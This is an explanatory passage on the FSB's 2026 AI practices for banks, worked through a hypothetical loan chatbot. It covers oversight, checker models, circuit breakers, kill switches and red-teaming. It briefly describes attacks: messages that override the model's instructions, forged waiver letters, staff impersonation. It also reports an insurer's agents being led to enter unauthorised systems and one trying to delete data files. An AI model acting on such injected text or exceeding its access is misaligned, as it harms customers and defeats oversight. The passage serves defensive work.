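Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the practices are likely to influence supervisors anyway. But Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB didn't develop them for the risks of the most advanced models, although some would help manage those risks.

The practice on human oversight lists six common forms. The last column of this table applies them to the bank's chatbot.

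| FSB's term | What it means | Questions about early repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | An employee approves each reply |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | The chatbot replies alone, and an employee takes over difficult conversations |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor the system | Another AI reads every reply and alerts a reviewer |
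| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has | Managers decide whether the chatbot may discuss charges |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the AI | Staff block the subject |
| Contestability | Customers can appeal | A customer disputes the charge with a person |

Only human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to read a reply before the customer does. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. Its example of human-on-the-loop oversight is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries by itself. In the draft, the FSB also recommends that people periodically spot-check generative AI's outputs, but it doesn't specify how many outputs they should check.

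The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It says one misconception that weakens oversight is that human involvement makes it effective. It therefore suggests that firms also assess the overseers, for instance by investigating cases where someone approves everything an AI agent recommends. It also says that staff who didn't help build a system should monitor it after launch.

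Under the practice on performance, firms should decide what counts as acceptable before they see the results, where they can. This prevents a bank that set its limit at one wrong answer in 1,000 from later deciding that five is acceptable. After launch, firms should repeat their earlier tests, try new data and look for model drift. With AI agents, they should examine the steps as well as the result, because an agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them.

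The FSB acknowledges that as the use of AI agents grows, people can't practically monitor the agents' decisions in real time. Its draft instead proposes giving each agent its own identifier, logging its actions, specifying which actions are prohibited and which need human approval, and restricting its access to payment systems.

### What changed by October

The Financial Stability Board lists more than 120 organisations and individuals that responded to the consultation. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, found the account of benefits and risks fair and balanced in its *Response to Consultation*. GFMA, which represents capital markets firms, didn't want the practices to become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026).

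The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status, and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The advice on agents became firmer. The FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Some officials doubt the value of reading individual outputs, while the FSB wants more human approval where an agent could do serious damage. These positions are compatible because approving a few risky actions takes far less time than reading every message.

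The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways, according to 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). This seems wise, because an agent may repeat the same misunderstanding in thousands of conversations. A new employee will often ask a colleague about an odd instruction, and any misunderstanding affects only the customers they serve.

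### The Bank's model risk principles and IOSCO's toolkit

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets rules for managing the risk that models go wrong at UK banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they perform badly.

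The principles suit a chatbot less well than a credit score, because a chatbot combines a model, the bank's instructions, a program that fetches documents, and filters, each of which can change independently. Consortium members suggested testing both the whole system and each part.

Members also said that banks often have to classify generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, which leaves little room for lighter controls on harmless uses. They wanted banks to be able to take mitigating factors into account, which is reasonable if those factors actually limit the harm. A chatbot that can quote charges only from the customer's loan record is safer than one that composes its own answer, even if both use the same complex model. But if the bank later removes that restriction, it has to raise the rating.

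IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit is for supervisors, so it would affect a broker's chatbot mainly through what examiners ask to see. In 2021, IOSCO had already asked its members to require firms to test AI away from live systems before launch and to monitor it continuously afterwards. An examiner could therefore ask a broker for the tests it ran before the chatbot's last update, and for evidence that someone acted on any failures.

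### Limits on what the chatbot may do

Suppose the bank in the 2027 case lets its chatbot take repayments as well as answer questions. After the supplier's update, 100 of the chatbot's 2,000 monthly answers about early repayment are again wrong about the £180 charge.

The bank's simplest control is to limit the chatbot's permissions. The chatbot can read the customer's own loan agreement and request a repayment, but it can't open other customers' records, change a direct debit or waive a charge. In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase lists "least-privilege access", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, among its practices for agents.

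These limits prevent unauthorised actions, such as deleting files, even when someone has manipulated the model. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer described in the FSB's report found in tests that people could get its agents to try to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Permissions do much less to control what the chatbot says. A customer who gets the chatbot to promise to waive her £180 won't receive the waiver automatically, but she will have the promise in writing, and the bank may have to honour it. The bank can instruct the model never to promise waivers, but the model receives that instruction as text, just like the customer's messages, and a cleverly worded message can sometimes override it.

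Neither kind of limit stops the wrong answer about early repayment, because the chatbot is allowed to discuss charges. People still have to decide what the chatbot may do and revisit that decision whenever the bank adds a feature. They should also check its logs to see whether it is using more data than it needs, which the FSB's draft treats as a warning sign.

### Fixed software between the chatbot and the account

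In June the Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", where a language model interprets what the customer wants and conventional software decides whether to carry it out. Engineers use the term "harness" for the software that manages how a model runs and connects to other systems. Members said that definitions vary but that firms increasingly know how to build such controls.

In the loan example, the chatbot can't move money. It can only send a request, such as "repay this loan in full today". The program then goes through a fixed sequence:

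1. It confirms that the customer has logged in and that the loan is hers.
2. It takes the balance and the early repayment charge from the loan record, and ignores whatever the chatbot said about them.
3. It shows her the total, with the £180 on a separate line, and asks her to confirm.
4. It takes the payment and closes the loan, or does neither.

This would stop most of the harm from the faulty update. The customer still reads that repayment is free, but she sees the charge before she pays. Recording every case in which the chatbot said "free" and the loan record showed a £180 charge would also give the bank a good warning signal.

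The control doesn't protect a customer who reads the answer in the chat and transfers the money from another bank without reaching the confirmation screen. It also repeats any error in the loan record and can carry out the wrong request. If a customer wants to pay an extra £500 but the chatbot requests full repayment, every check succeeds, and only the customer can catch the mistake by noticing that the total is £6,180. Staff have to keep the program's rules in line with the bank's products and look into requests that it rejects.

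### A second AI that reads every message

Software can easily compare a quoted charge with the loan record, but "you can pay it off whenever you like" contains no figure to compare. To catch that sentence, the bank needs a tool that can interpret its wording, usually another language model. That model can check all 100,000 answers before they go out and hold the doubtful ones for a reviewer.

Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. Suppose the checker catches 60% of wrong answers, and the bank considers adding more checkers that are equally good. If their mistakes are unrelated, each new one catches 60% of what the others missed. But suppose that half of the chatbot's errors come from something all the models share, such as the same outdated price list or the same tendency to misread a clause. No checker then catches any of that half. If *c* is the proportion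 of errors that all the models share, *s* the proportion of the others that one checker catches and *k* the number of checkers, the proportion that gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)ᵏ

The table shows how many of 100 wrong answers reach customers when *s* is 0.6.

| Number of checkers | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 16 | 58 |
| 3 | 6 | 53 |

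If the checkers make the same errors as the chatbot, the bank could buy ten of them and still let 50 wrong answers through. It might also become overconfident, because every checker would mark all 50 as correct.

Using a checking model from a different supplier may not prevent shared errors. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a warning from members in October 2025 that similar models can produce correlated errors "even across different vendors". The FSB's draft says that comparing two models helps most when the second provides a different perspective, such as by using different data or methods. A checker that reads the customer's signed agreement is therefore probably more useful than a stronger one that reads the same price list as the chatbot.

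Shankar S, who responded to the FSB as an individual, thought its practice on human oversight lacked the most important criterion, independence from the system being overseen. The criticism is a good one, and bank staff could act on it by collecting 50 mistakes that customers or reviewers have found in the live chatbot and counting how many the checker catches. Invented mistakes, such as a changed digit, may be much easier to catch, so a test that uses only those could make the checker look better than it is.

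People also have to review the checker's false alarms. If it holds 2% of correct answers, the customers who should have received them must wait for a reviewer.

### When a case goes to a person

The FSB's draft gives examples of when a chatbot should hand over to an employee: its output has a low confidence score, software detects frustration in the customer's messages, or there are more requests than the chatbot can handle. These are useful, but none would catch the mistake about early repayment. An answer based on a misreading of the agreement may still have a high confidence score, and the customer isn't frustrated, because she has just been told she can save money. Shankar S objected in particular to relying on the AI's own confidence.

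The bank could require approval whenever a request would close an account, the chatbot's answer conflicts with the loan record, or a customer mentions a bereavement. These triggers are better for this case because they don't depend on how the conversation seems to be going. If 500 customers a month ask through the chatbot to repay a loan in full, and an employee spends five minutes checking each request, the checks take about 42 hours a month, a small fraction of the time needed to read every answer.

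The draft also suggests requiring approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. This protects against one large loss but not many small ones. If the threshold is £10,000, an agent can overcharge thousands of customers £180 each without reaching it, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

Escalation fails if the reviewer approves everything. An employee who sees 500 correct requests in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. The fixed program should therefore show them the reason for the alert, such as "chatbot said free, record says £180", instead of the entire conversation.

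### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically stops or restricts a system when a measurement crosses a limit. Consortium members suggested in February that firms may need predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk uses of AI. JPMorgan Chase also lists them, along with ways for people to override an agent.

Suppose the bank stops the chatbot from answering questions about early repayment if the checker flags five or more of its answers on the subject in one day. The chatbot gives about 67 of these answers a day. While it works properly, the checker produces about 1.3 false flags a day, and the breaker trips by mistake roughly once every 85 days. After the faulty update, about three answers a day are wrong. If the checker catches 60% of those, flags rise to about 3.3 a day on average, and the daily chance of five or more rises from 1% to 23%.

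The breaker would therefore catch the bad update after about four days on average. By then about 14 customers would have received the wrong answer, compared with 400 in the 2027 case. If the bank lowered the limit to four flags, it would catch the problem in two or three days but block the subject needlessly about every three weeks.

This works only if the checker can detect the mistake. If it misreads the agreement the same way the chatbot does, the number of flags doesn't rise and the breaker never trips. A breaker that counts conflicts between the chatbot's answers and the loan record avoids that problem, and one that counts complaints about charges is a slower backup.

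People set the limits, investigate when a circuit breaker trips and decide when to restore the service. Staff under pressure from waiting customers may switch the chatbot back on before anyone has found the cause.

### When switching off does harm

Some Consortium members questioned whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by holding up payments across the financial system when it shuts down a faulty system.

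The same can happen on a smaller scale at the bank. If it turns the whole chatbot off and a quarter of its customers telephone instead, staff have to answer more than 800 extra calls a day. At ten minutes each, those calls take up the working day of about 20 people. Meanwhile, a customer who has lost her card has to wait to block it, and another misses a loan payment because he can't reach anyone. These customers may lose more than £180.

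Switching the system off in the middle of a task is also dangerous. If it has taken a customer's money but not yet closed her loan, she may go on paying interest on a debt she has repaid. The last step of the fixed sequence therefore has to happen completely or not at all.

The FSB's draft describes a kill switch as a range of measures, from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from AI to people. The bank could prepare to respond in stages, first sending questions about early repayment to staff, then stopping the chatbot from taking payments, then limiting it to prewritten answers, and turning it off only if those steps failed. Customers should be able to block a lost card at every stage, preferably through software that doesn't use the language model.

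Many banks may be poorly prepared to shut off an AI system. Stephen T, another individual respondent, cited a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals in which 34% said kill-switch protocols were the AI risk their institution was least prepared for. The figure doesn't show how many banks lack a working kill switch.

A bank's backup plan may also work only if other banks do not need theirs at the same time. The Consortium's group on contagion pointed out that the effects of a shared supplier's failure can spread within minutes. Customers with accounts at several banks would then telephone all of them around the same time. The group wanted supervisors to ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

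### Tests with hostile and unusual inputs

In red-teaming, staff try to make the system misbehave. The FSB's draft recommends this for language models and agents, both before and after launch. For the loan chatbot, testers might paste in a forged letter from the bank that waives the charge, or claim to be an employee with permission to see another customer's loan. Testing ordinary questions matters just as much, such as one that mixes Polish and English, or one from a widow about a loan she and her husband took out together.

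The draft notes that small changes to a question can significantly alter a model's answer, and suggests asking the same question repeatedly at different times. Testers could word the question about early repayment in 200 different ways. If one wording in five triggered the mistake, they would almost certainly find it, but if only one in 500 did, they would have a 33% chance of finding it.

Wargaming tests the people as well as the software. The bank could simulate a supplier's outage on the last Friday of the month and see whether staff can find the switch, who is authorised to use it, and how long customers wait. The exercise can reveal problems that testing the model would miss, such as the only person able to block a subject being on holiday.

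Tests cover only what somebody thought to try, on the version running at the time, so the bank has to know when its supplier changes the model. UK Finance, the banking trade body, told the FSB that the practices on suppliers work only if AI providers cooperate, and that expectations should reflect what firms can realistically find out. A bank can't test specifically for an update it hasn't heard about, but it can put its list of test questions to the chatbot every morning, which would often reveal the change without the supplier's help. The FSB's draft also allows for a firm to decide against using a provider when no other control makes up for the missing information.

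### Four steps for handling a failure

The Consortium's group on unusual uses of AI found that quite different systems fail in similar ways. It proposed four steps to take when a system's outputs no longer match expectations. The table applies them to the faulty update.

| Step | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of failure | The model confuses free extra payments with repaying the whole loan |
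| Detect how it shows up, using signals that staff can observe | The chatbot says "free" where the loan record says £180. More customers abandon the payment when they see the total |
| Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it | The conversation, the version of the model, the bank's instructions, the document the chatbot used and the loan record |
| Contain it with controls defined in advance | Block the subject, return to the previous version and send the questions to staff |

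The steps are most useful if the bank works through them before launch, so that it doesn't have to design a circuit breaker while customers are getting wrong answers. The group suggested the approach for use across firms, but the minutes contain no record of a trial. The approach is limited because a bank can list only the types of failure it has imagined. It still depends on random samples, complaints and employees who notice something odd to find the others.

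Consortium members also wanted firms to report AI incidents in a more standard form so that firms could learn from each other. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in measuring such risks, proposed to the FSB that firms classify incidents by source, type and consequence. It also wanted them to consider how long they need to detect, contain and reverse an error. Separating these times is helpful because a bank can be fast at only some of these steps. With the circuit breaker, the loan bank might detect the mistake in four days, contain it within an hour and take weeks to correct it.

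The four steps end with containment, so the bank also needs a plan to correct the answers that 14 customers received before the breaker tripped.
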